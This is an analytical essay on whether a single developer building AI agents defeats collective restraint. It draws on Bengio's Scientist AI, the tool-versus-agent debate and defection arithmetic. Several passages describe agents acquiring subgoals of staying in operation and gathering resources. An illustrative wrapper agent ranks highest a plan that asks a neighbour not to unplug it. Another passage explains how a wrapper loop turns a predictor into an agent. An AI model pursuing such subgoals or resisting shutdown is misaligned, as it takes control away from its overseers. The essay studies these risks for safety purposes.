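# Why one developer building AI agents defeats collective restraint

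## The argument that one agent builder is enough

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps with little human direction. Non-agentic AI answers, predicts or explains but doesn't pursue goals in the world. Some AI safety researchers think the worst dangers of advanced AI come from agents, and want developers to build powerful non-agentic systems instead. Abstention is the policy of not building agents above some level of capability. A defector is anyone who builds or releases such agents while others abstain, whether deliberately, carelessly or because they disagree with the policy.

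People who raise the main objection to abstention accept that non-agentic AI would be safe. They still expect catastrophe, because everyone capable of building agents would have to hold back, and one careless company or secret state programme could build them anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and leading advocate of non-agentic AI, raised the same objection to his own proposal when he published it in 2023.

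### What makes a system an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. An AI system on a sealed-off computer has a few, since it can still influence the people who talk to it, and an internet connection gives it many more. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, while a program that only estimates how likely each label is for a picture doesn't prefer any answer. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

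Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness all come in degrees. The chess program has a goal and plays superbly, but its affordances are limited to moves on the board. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three properties to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one of them takes away most of the risk of losing control. This makes highly intelligent non-agentic AI conceivable. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build such a system, describe the plan as pursuing intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness.

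Other people can put back the ingredients of agency that a designer takes out. A language model that has only learned to match human text has no goals, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but a user can write a goal into its input and carry out whatever it proposes. Whether a system is an agent depends partly on the person running it, so the case for abstention has to cover users as well as designers.

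### The argument in steps

The objection runs as follows.

1. Non-agentic AI is safe.
2. AI agents of sufficient capability can cause a catastrophe.
3. One such agent, or one builder of such agents, is enough.
4. Over time, somebody will build one.
5. So the safety of non-agentic AI does not make the world safe.

The opening premise is a concession, and its defenders have grown bolder. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "now very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, and in July LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for a predictor of this sort. The objection would survive even a perfect proof, because it concerns what other people build. (The premise also has to leave misuse aside. A person could ask a system without goals how to make a weapon.)

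Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger of agents comes from subgoals. Staying in operation and gaining control over resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has reason to seek both, and people who might switch it off are an obstacle. This supports the word "can" in the second premise, but it does not establish how often a capable agent would cause the worst harm it could.

The claim that one agent builder is enough has a strict form and a looser one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stated the strict form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in a Lawfare review, they write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with anything like current techniques, then everyone on Earth will die. In the looser form, one agent might be enough, depending on its abilities and what opposes it. Most of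 the evidence can bear only on the looser form, which yields a probability rather than near certainty.

### Bengio's concession of May 2023

In *AI Scientists*, one of two blog posts he published that month, Bengio proposed systems modelled on an ideal theoretical scientist, which would explain the world without acting in it. Their builders would avoid the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system's goals match what people want. But he wrote under the heading "The political challenge" that guidelines for safe AI would not stop "ill-intentioned or unwitting humans" from building the unsafe kind, especially where it offered a military or commercial advantage. Some people, he wrote, would like to see superhuman AI replace humanity. He suggested national and international regulation, citing the agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as examples, but wondered whether the current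 world order was well suited to the task.

In the companion post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio wrote that once many people can get a recipe for a catastrophically harmful autonomous AI, one or a few genocidal humans are enough to cause disaster. He contrasted this with the nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region at a time. Even without malice, an army preparing for cyberwar or a company fighting for market share may give its AI systems more autonomy because they perform better that way, and find out too late what subgoals the systems have adopted.

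Bengio was more careful about the step from "could" to "will" than some who have since taken up the argument. His formal claim is only that somebody could build a rogue AI. He agreed that this does not mean anybody will, then described the kinds of people who might. He suggested that a ban on giving autonomy to systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would be a good start. Companies passed that threshold long ago, so abstention today would need a much higher one.

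Later in 2023, Bengio wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he was confident a superhuman question-answering system without goals could be both useful and safe. But he also thought it would not be hard to turn one into an autonomous agent by writing a wrapper, which is ordinary software that calls a model in a loop and carries out what it proposes. Hobbyists were already doing this to ChatGPT with a program named Auto-GPT. He concluded that a recipe for safe AI was "not sufficient" without a political and social setting in which people follow it.

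### Weakest links, sums and best shots

Economists studied this kind of problem long before AI, in their work on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped supply them. Theorists used to assume that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available to everyone is the smallest contribution any member makes, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest.

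The security of a shared house at night is a weakest-link case, because one tenant who forgets to lock the front door leaves the whole house open. A collection for a retiring colleague depends on the sum of what people put in. A party lost in the hills is a best-shot case, because it needs only one member who can read a map, and a second adds little. The economist Scott Barrett gives matching examples for states in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. Smallpox eradication depended on every country, down to the last case of endemic smallpox in Somalia in 1977. The climate responds to total emissions, and a single country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of all.

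Abstention is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines the result for everyone. If nineteen companies abstain from building powerful agents and one builds them, those agents still exist, and no extra restraint by the nineteen makes up for that.

Perhaps surprisingly, Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short the least under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports free riding in laboratory experiments that fits this prediction. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Brooks, reproduces a small textbook game that shows why. Two players may each pay 1, and each receives 2 only if both pay. If one player pays, the other ends up with 1 by paying and 0 by shirking, so neither can gain by free riding.

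If AI developers were playing that game, abstention would hold once it was in place. But a defector may expect a prize. If, in the example, a player who shirks while the other contributes receives 3, for a lead in the market or on the battlefield, each does better by defecting. Barrett seems to have had this difference in mind when he planned *Why cooperate?*, which has one chapter on weakest links and a separate one on mutual restraint, on "agreeing what states ought not to do". Abstention shares features of both, because the least restrained developer determines the outcome and each developer is tempted to defect.

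Whether an actor defects then depends largely on what it believes about the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government which understood the danger would see nothing to gain, since the builder dies along with everyone else. They think people who expect some state to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This is a good argument about actors who share their view of the odds, but it gives no protection against a capable actor who does not. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, since they also want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force.

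The number of participants matters less than their variety. Five similar companies are a smaller problem than five companies, a defence ministry and an individual with a grudge. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian found that adding participants does not change the reliability of a weakest-link system if they are all alike. If some find it harder to take care than others, each new participant may be someone who finds it harder than anyone so far, which makes the system less reliable.

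Defence against harmful agents may follow a different rule. Hirshleifer illustrated weakest links with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Brooks objected that a nervous resident can protect himself without relying on his neighbours by putting a dyke round his own land. This takes more dyke, however. If two residents split a square island equally, one who encloses his own half must build three side-lengths instead of the two that cover his share of the coast, so together they build five lengths instead of four.

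Some defences against AI agents look like best-shot goods: one capable defender finds a flaw in widely used software, and everyone receives the repair. Others are weakest-link goods, because each hospital and water company has to install the repair and an attacker can look for one that has not. Hirshleifer found that people are most inclined to leave best-shot goods to somebody else. Barrett is more optimistic where survival is at stake, and expects that a single country would pay for the asteroid mission alone if it had to. But it is doubtful that governments would see a dangerous agent as clearly as an approaching asteroid.

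### The arithmetic of defection

The premise that somebody will build an agent sooner or later has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that each of n actors defects in any given year with probability p. One actor holds back for the year with probability 1 − p, all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n, and all of them do so for t years with probability (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one defection is what remains:

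1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

A defection may not lead to catastrophe. If each one does with probability q, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pq)^(nt). The table uses p = 2% for illustration because nobody has measured the real value.

| Actors | Years | Chance of at least one defection | Chance of catastrophe if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 63.6% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 1 | 63.6% | 9.5% |
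| 50 | 10 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

If five actors are each 98% likely to hold back in any year, there is a 63.6% chance that at least one will defect within ten years. Fifty such actors reach the same figure in one year, because only the product of actors and years counts. If q, the chance that a defection causes disaster, is 10%, the chance of disaster over the same period is about 9.5%. (This is more than a tenth of 63.6% because there may be more than one defection, each with its own chance of disaster.) The bottom row should worry anyone who relies on a partial defence, because cutting q to a tenth makes the wait for a disaster only about ten times as long, and a tenfold increase in the number of possible defectors would cancel that gain.

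Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula to engineered plagues, with the stricter assumption that the first release is always fatal. His rule of thumb is that the median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by the product of the number of actors and each actor's yearly probability of release. For five actors at 2% each, the median time to the first defection is about seven years.

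Averages hide differences between actors. In his later *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos considers 2,755 organisations, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague. The median survival time is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15% chance, it drops to 4.2 years. In the smaller example, if four developers each have a 0.5% yearly probability of defecting and the fifth has 8%, the average is still 2%. The chance of a defection within ten years is 64.5%, hardly changed, but without the fifth developer it would be 18%. A regulator would do more good by finding that developer than by making the other four perfect.

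Bengio proposed a similar calculation in his FAQ. He asked experts for the probability A that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI; the probability B that someone would then order it to do something catastrophic; the probability C that someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned; and the probability D that existing defences would hold. The risk is A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D), which is about 19% if each probability is one half. The factor 1 − D plays the same role as q. He also remarked that restricting access a thousandfold would reduce the risk by almost as much. The table also shows a less than proportional reduction, since a tenfold cut from fifty actors to five lowers the one-year chance of defection from 63.6% to 9.6%, a little less than sevenfold.

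This argument assumes that actors decide independently and that the probabilities stay constant. Neither assumption is realistic, and the resulting errors do not all bias the conclusion in the same direction.

Actors' decisions to defect are not independent when they face the same conditions. Suppose there are two equally likely political climates. In one, a strong norm holds and nobody defects. In the other, each actor has a 4% chance of defecting each year. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of five actors defects within ten years falls from 63.6% to 43.5%, because the defections are concentrated in the second climate. A pressure that affects every actor, such as a war or a sudden commercial breakthrough, increases the risk. If it raises the annual chance of defection to 10% for all five, the ten-year figure is 99.5%.

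The assumption that p stays constant matters even more for the words "over time". With any fixed p above zero, the chance of a defection approaches certainty as the years pass. But if p starts at 2% for each of five actors and halves every year, as it might while a norm takes hold, the chance that any of them ever defects stays below about 18%. If building an agent gets cheaper each year, n grows and a defection is likely sooner than the table suggests. The fourth premise is therefore a forecast about which of these trends will be stronger, and it needs its own evidence.

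One developer can defeat collective restraint even when every developer means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine actors who all want what is best for everyone, but who judge a risky project separately and with random error. The project goes ahead if even the most optimistic actor judges it beneficial. In their example, the project is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error, so each actor has roughly a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half. A developer who sincerely believes its agents are safe is much like one of these actors.

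One reply is that an actor's decision makes a difference only if everyone else has judged the project harmful and held back, which a thoughtful actor will treat as evidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on this to show that following one's own impression is not an equilibrium among such actors. Bostrom and colleagues had allowed for this by having their ideal actor demand a clearly larger apparent benefit as the group grows. This correction works for people who share an aim and know that others have considered the same question, but an actor who wants to win a market has no reason to make it.

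### Two ways to defeat restraint

A defector can defeat abstention by causing the harm directly, when the agent it builds escapes control or does what a malicious owner wants. This is the case q measures. A defector can also set off unravelling, in which one defection puts the others at too great a disadvantage if they keep abstaining, so they defect in turn. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the underlying pressure: a developer that slows down for safety alone bears the competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large.

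Unravelling can start with an agent that is profitable but not dangerous. In the formula, the first defection raises p for every other developer. If the first defection by one of five developers raised the yearly probability for each of the remaining four from 2% to 50%, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would follow within a year, and the world would soon contain many agents from builders under pressure to hurry. A low value of q for the first agent would then be little comfort. Preventing direct harm requires stopping or containing the first agent, but unravelling can still be halted after the first defection if the others can afford to go on abstaining.

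Two replies to the argument address these dangers, each through a different term of the formula. The first is that leading companies and states can set norms and back them with penalties, which lowers p for everyone and keeps one violation from leading to others. The second is that agents built later would face defenders already in place, which lowers q, so a defection need not become a catastrophe.

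## The debate of 2012 to 2016 over building only tools

Eleven years before Bengio published his proposal, a charity evaluator and a founder of an AI safety nonprofit debated much the same idea, which they called tool AI. In this debate, a tool is a non-agentic system that works out what its user could do and leaves the user to do it. The participants first asked whether tools would be safe, but within four years the debate had shifted to whether anyone would be content with only tools.

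### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. The Institute expected someone to build a superintelligent agent and wanted a theory of alignment ready first. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the theory, because nobody could test it before everything depended on it. He thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design.

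Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver take it or ask for another. He said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate these two steps. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software, and he expected advanced AI to work the same way by default. The post *Tools versus agents* applies the distinction to a request to prevent human suffering. A system might come up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases, and a person who reads them can reject the first.

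Karnofsky also answered objections he had heard. If an AI had to improve itself to become powerful, he argued, programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and keep the resulting tool. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun other teams. He didn't deny this, but replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down to apply the Institute's theory, and that the right response was "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs". The first prominent case for tools therefore depended on somebody restraining defectors, though Karnofsky did not say who would do it or how.

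Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the Institute later that year, and much of his reply concerned safety. Google Maps can search a road network with standard methods, but a system that designs medicines has too many possibilities to check them all, so it has to take shortcuts that its users may not understand. Showing users the result is also hard. If the system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by looking whether the protein will fold as predicted. Asking for plans that people find understandable creates another problem, because the program then searches for whatever has the desired effect on its reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter: a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the system predicts certain death, and the patient gives up and dies, which removes the disease at no cost.

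People who raise the defector objection grant that non-agentic AI is safe, so they can set all this aside. Yudkowsky's remarks on ordinary software are more relevant to them. Karnofsky had said that software is mostly used to advise people, and Yudkowsky pointed out that most of it acts without human input. For example, computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that request input because those are the ones they deal with. Yudkowsky argued that designers usually leave human advice out because it is too slow or expensive, or adds too little. Commenters went further and concluded that the Institute's preferred design didn't matter, because somebody who found agents quicker or cheaper would build one anyway.

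### Armstrong's argument about the best plan

Stuart Armstrong found a different weakness in separating planning from doing. In his post *Tools want to become agents*, a user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the money, energy and influence the user has. The tool is also one of the user's resources, and perhaps the most capable. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the program only has to rank plans. The user may not notice that the plan turns the tool into an agent. The conversion might be a side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so closely, that it effectively becomes an agent.

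One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would simply stop. Armstrong answered that the plan the tool had suggested before stopping could still be a plan for making it an agent. He conceded that his example was a toy one, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

The argument also depends on a person carrying out the plan, and a user committed to abstention can refuse. But refusing means repeatedly giving up the option that the tool ranks highest, and a user who doesn't read the plan closely could defect unintentionally.

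### Gwern's two arguments

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, made the fullest case against relying on tools. Gwern argued that agents would beat tools because they act faster and become more intelligent.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a person's approval takes up a share h of the time a process needs, and the rest of the process becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

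1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a human accounts for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, speeding up the software can never make the decision more than 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so no improvement to the program can make them more than twice as fast.

Keeping the person therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as the AI improves. Say a system spends 50 minutes on a task and a person spends 10 minutes approving the result. A rival who skips the approval finishes in 50 minutes instead of 60, a modest advantage that a careful company might well forgo. If both systems become a hundred times faster, the careful company needs ten and a half minutes and its rival needs half a minute, which makes the rival 21 times as fast. A company may then do better to drop the person, even if the AI makes worse decisions.

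The person may also stop being much use as a check. Gwern describes how grandmasters who played chess with computer help at first chose most of the moves themselves, then handed over most of the play and picked among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007 more and more games turned on human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. People who approve a system's output all day lose the skill to correct it, much as drivers do who follow satellite navigation. (A bored approver is still able to refuse an order to do something monstrous, and the chess record has no bearing on that.)

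Gwern thought the argument about intelligence was more important. It starts from a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it does better where acting helps. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

He argues that acting often does help, even with pure prediction, and gives examples that start inside a neural network and move outwards. While it computes an answer, a network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep working and what to look up in a memory. During training, a program can choose which examples to learn from next and how large a correction to make after each. It can also request data that nobody has collected yet. Another program can choose the network's design.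 Finally, a system can act on the outside world and learn from what happens.

A system that chooses its own training data can learn from far fewer examples. It might, for instance, have to find the point on a scale where "safe" turns into "unsafe", to within a thousandth of the scale. If it learns from randomly chosen examples, it needs about a thousand. If it can pick each example, it asks about the middle, discards the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeats this with the half that remains. Ten questions are enough, because halving the scale ten times leaves less than a thousandth of it. Most real problems are less tidy, but Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern, in which the number of examples needed grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error.

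His example of action in an environment is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. Then it played against itself, reached positions that no human game contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength. A system trained only on good players' games has no examples of the blunders they avoid, so it may respond badly when an opponent makes one.

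But Gwern's list groups together very different things. A network that chooses which part of a picture to examine has no goal in the world and takes no action in it. Karnofsky could accept nearly all the choices inside a network, and most of those made during training, and still call the result a tool. The dispute is about the last step, where the system runs experiments, spends money or writes to people. Gwern's evidence for that step comes mainly from games and other settings where mistakes do little harm.

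Karnofsky moved some way towards the same view that year. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled guessing that experts were unworried about AI because they had something like the tool-agent distinction in mind. He had since found that few of them had considered the matter. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He still saw potential in tools, but thought the approach more likely than before to prove infeasible.

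### Why a world of tools might be unstable

Gwern concluded that a world which uses only tools is in a "highly unstable equilibrium". No company is at a disadvantage while all of them use tools, but the first to switch to agents gets a faster and cleverer system, and every company that stays with tools loses ground to it. Customers add to the pressure, since a person who asks for directions mostly wants to reach the destination. People also differ, so some will choose agents whatever everyone else does. Gwern says "the pressure will always be there", though regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

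This explains why somebody would defect first and why others would feel pressed to follow, but not how many would follow. One developer might hold back while a single rival sells agents but not when five do, and another might never give in. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled situations of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He considered people who choose between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, when what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have joined. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

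Ten AI developers might each have a threshold for how many others must build agents before they do, ranging from 0 to 9. The developer with threshold 0 builds agents regardless of the others. That is enough for the developer with threshold 1 to follow, those two are enough for the developer with threshold 2, and so on until all ten build agents.

If the one developer with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first developer would still defect, but no one would follow after only one defection, so the other nine would keep abstaining.

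| Thresholds of the ten developers | Average threshold | Number who defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1 for all ten | 1 | 0 |
| 0 for all ten | 0 | 10 |

One defector therefore defeats collective restraint only under some distributions of willingness, and the average says little about which. In the fourth row every developer is itching to build agents and would do so as soon as one rival did, yet nobody moves. In the first row most are quite reluctant and all of them defect. For a regulator who can't stop the most willing developer, the next most willing is the one to work on. A penalty that makes it wait for one more rival keeps nine developers abstaining, whereas the same penalty applied to the most reluctant developer saves only that one. (This concerns unravelling only,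 not direct harm from the first agent.)

The result in the second row is fragile. Suppose the most reluctant developer, with a threshold of 9, carelessly releases an agent. There are now two defectors, which is enough for both developers with a threshold of 2 to defect. That makes four, and the rest follow. All ten also defect if the first defector is the market leader and the others count its defection as two. Granovetter made a similar adjustment for friends, whose example might count for twice as much as a stranger's. A secret defection triggers no others, because people respond to what they see.

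Chance also decides which developers exist, so two industries drawn from the same mix of attitudes could end up in opposite states. Granovetter imagined crowds of a hundred drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. In 51% of these crowds, at most one person would riot, because the crowd would lack either an instigator or anyone ready to follow a lone instigator. The same calculation for ten developers, with thresholds from 0 to 9 equally common, gives about 48%.

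Real developers don't apply exact thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates what happens when people sometimes act too early or too late. In groups of a hundred with exact thresholds, only a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone. With an average error rate of about 3% per person, the cascades went to completion, because sooner or later someone acted early and restarted a stalled cascade. This favours Gwern's position, since it suggests that defection may resume after it stalls. But in groups of ten, the results remained highly unpredictable even after a hundred rounds. The number of companies that can build the most capable AI is much closer to ten than to a hundred, so we can't safely forecast whether restraint would collapse or hold.

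### The objection from specialisation

Developers have since found a way to build very intelligent systems that Gwern's second argument doesn't fit well. Most of the computing behind the early large language models went into training them to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text. A model takes no actions while it learns this, and it could hardly learn so much if it had to act and wait for a reward at every step. Developers then use comparatively little further training and software to turn the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. Those who make this objection say that the intelligence is in the predictor and that an agent is one specialised use of it. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way of learning to control something complex. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) also argued against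 picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals.

If this is right, a company that doesn't build agents gives up only their advantage in speed and need not fall behind in intelligence. That loss may be bearable in fields where speed matters little, such as mathematics or the design of a drug that will spend years in trials. Developers' thresholds would then be higher than Gwern supposed, and a defection would be less likely to spread.

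If the objection is right that nearly all the intelligence is in the predictor, however, a defector who gets hold of one only has to add a wrapper program to make an agent. Abstainers who build better predictors would then make defection easier for everyone else. The objection is also somewhat weaker than when people first made it, because developers now put far more computing into agentic training, which uses trial and error on tasks that require many actions. They would have little reason to pay for this if prediction alone gave them all the ability they wanted.

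### How the prediction looks in 2026

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a LessWrong post, credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but judged that Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could. Three years later, the leading developers all sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says, as Gwern would have, that this is because users want agents and supplying them makes business sense.

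Gwern was clearly right that people would prefer agents. It is harder to say whether he was right that restraint would be unstable, because the leading developers never agreed to build only tools. The chatbots of 2022 mostly answered questions because nobody could yet make them into reliable agents, and developers built agents once they could.

Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from a collective result. He described two nearly identical crowds that newspapers would report very differently, one as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. Similarly, if ten AI developers all build agents, their thresholds might range from 0 to 9, in which case nine of them would have held back if the first had. Or all ten might have a threshold of 0, in which case each would have built agents whatever the others did. Telling these cases apart would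 require finding developers that could have built agents but held back until their rivals went ahead. The commercial history looks more like the bottom row of the table, with several companies pursuing agents as soon as their models were good enough.

Any policy of abstention now has to start with everyone already building agents, at least below the capability level it sets. Granovetter mentions that a cascade can run backwards, and the ten developers show how. Suppose each will return to abstaining once fewer rivals are building agents than its threshold requires. If a regulator shuts down the agents of the developer with threshold 0, the developer with threshold 9 sees only eight rivals left and stops. The one with threshold 8 then sees seven and stops too, and so on to the last. But this assumes that giving up agents is as easy as not building them was. A company that has signed up customers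 and reorganised its own work around agents will probably wait for many more rivals to stop first.

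## Scientist AI, a design without goals, and how it could become an agent

Companies that depend on agents are unlikely to give them up without a substitute that can do much of the same work. Bengio proposes Scientist AI, an idea that grew out of his 2023 blog posts. In February 2025, he and his colleagues published a research plan for it. They also described how a user could turn the finished system into an agent, which gives a concrete form to the objection that one defector could defeat collective restraint.

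### How the design works

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true given X.

Suppose a pot of basil is wilting. The world model might have two theories: the plant is thirsty (70%), or its roots are rotting from too much water (30%). The owner then reports that the soil is wet. Wet soil is certain if the roots are rotting but has a 5% chance if the plant is thirsty, so by Bayes' rule the probability of rot rises to about 90%. Next the owner asks whether the basil will recover by Friday if it gets more water. If a thirsty plant would recover with probability 90% and a rotting one with probability 10%, the inference machine weights these figures by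 the probability of each theory and returns 18%. If the owner instead lets the soil dry out, and a thirsty plant then has a 5% chance of recovering and a rotting one 60%, the machine returns 54%.

In general, with T standing for a theory, the machine computes

P(Y | X, data) = the sum over all T of P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

A real system would have too many theories to list, so a neural network would approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. The owner of the basil still decides what to do. The system would calculate the chance that the plant dies, and the calculation would not depend on which outcome anyone wants.

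### What each feature is for

The most important safeguard is the training objective. A system that learns by reinforcement gets a higher score when its actions change its surroundings in the right way. Scientist AI's score depends only on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data and prior assumptions, so its answers can't raise the score by changing events. This should prevent the system from learning to steer them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. A forecaster has the same incentive if its predictions are scored against the results of matches it can influence.

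The inference machine also keeps no memory between queries, and the same query always gets the same answer. An agent needs a lasting record of its goal and situation. Without one, the machine could not carry a plan from one answer to the next, even if it had a hidden goal.

Bengio and colleagues also want every question to have a single correct probability. If voters read an election forecast, it might come true whichever candidate it names, so a system free to choose the forecast could decide the election. Their remedy is to ask the system about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the forecast. The system should also refuse contradictory questions, because any answer to them counts as correct, which again leaves the system dangerously free to choose.

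Language models learn by imitating text, much of it written by people who want something, and may pick up human drives from it. Scientist AI's training data would record "someone wrote X" separately from "X is true". The system would then have to explain why the person wrote X, and one possible explanation is that the person was lying.

### The conversion loop

Bengio and colleagues openly describe how Scientist AI could be turned into an agent. A user asks the system what to do to reach a goal, acts on the answer, feeds the new observations and the system's earlier outputs into the next query, and repeats. The basil's owner could set this up before going on holiday, using a pump, a moisture sensor and a short wrapper program.

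| Step | What happens with the basil | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what would best achieve a goal | The program asks for the chance of recovery with water (18%) and without (54%), and picks the higher | Goal-directedness, because one outcome now counts as better |
| Act on the answer | The program leaves the pump off | Affordances |
| Feed back what happened | The next query mentions yesterday's decision and today's moisture reading | Memory and awareness of the situation |
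| Repeat | The program does this every morning for a month | Pursuit of the goal over many steps without a person |

Intelligence, the remaining ingredient of agency, was there from the start. If h is the record of everything done and observed so far, the program always takes the action a that gives the highest value of

P(goal | h, a)

This is how decision theorists define a rational agent when its goal is either reached or missed. Yet the inference machine hasn't changed, and it still has no memory and no preference about the basil. The agent is the machine, program and pump together, so a proof that the machine has no hidden goals doesn't cover the agent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their own proof doesn't cover agents built on the system.

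The same ranking can produce the subgoals that make agents dangerous. Suppose the owner also gives the program an email account and some money. Paying a neighbour to repot the basil in dry compost might raise its chance of recovery to 73%, and asking the neighbour not to unplug the pump might add another percentage point or two. Nobody gave the program a goal of staying switched on, but it would rank a plan that includes this request above one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such risks could return once people ask for plans, even though the system has no reward to maximise.

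This agent would be clumsy because a program that compares only one day's options at a time will miss plans whose benefits come later. Comparing whole plans is harder, since five possible amounts of water each day give 78,125 watering schedules for a single week. A user can get around this by asking what a capable agent would do next, which is one form of the loop that Bengio and colleagues describe. The result may still be worse than an agent with agentic training, which would matter to a company trying to win a market, but much less to someone who only needs an agent good enough to do harm. Bengio and colleagues note that a user can also create an agent by accident, by automating one more step without thinking of the result as an agent.

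### Security, law and the guardrail

Bengio and colleagues propose to deal with misuse through security around the system, laws, and guardrails that check an AI system's output before it can affect the world. For security, a developer might keep the system on its own servers, where staff can cut off a user whose queries look like a conversion loop. They stress that technical measures are not enough without legislation and international treaties.

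The guardrail uses Scientist AI to check an action that an agent proposes. Scientist AI considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would break at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The guardrail can check Scientist AI's own answers in the same way, including those used in a loop that turns it into an agent. In his conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio described the guardrail as a monitor for agents that nobody has reason to trust.

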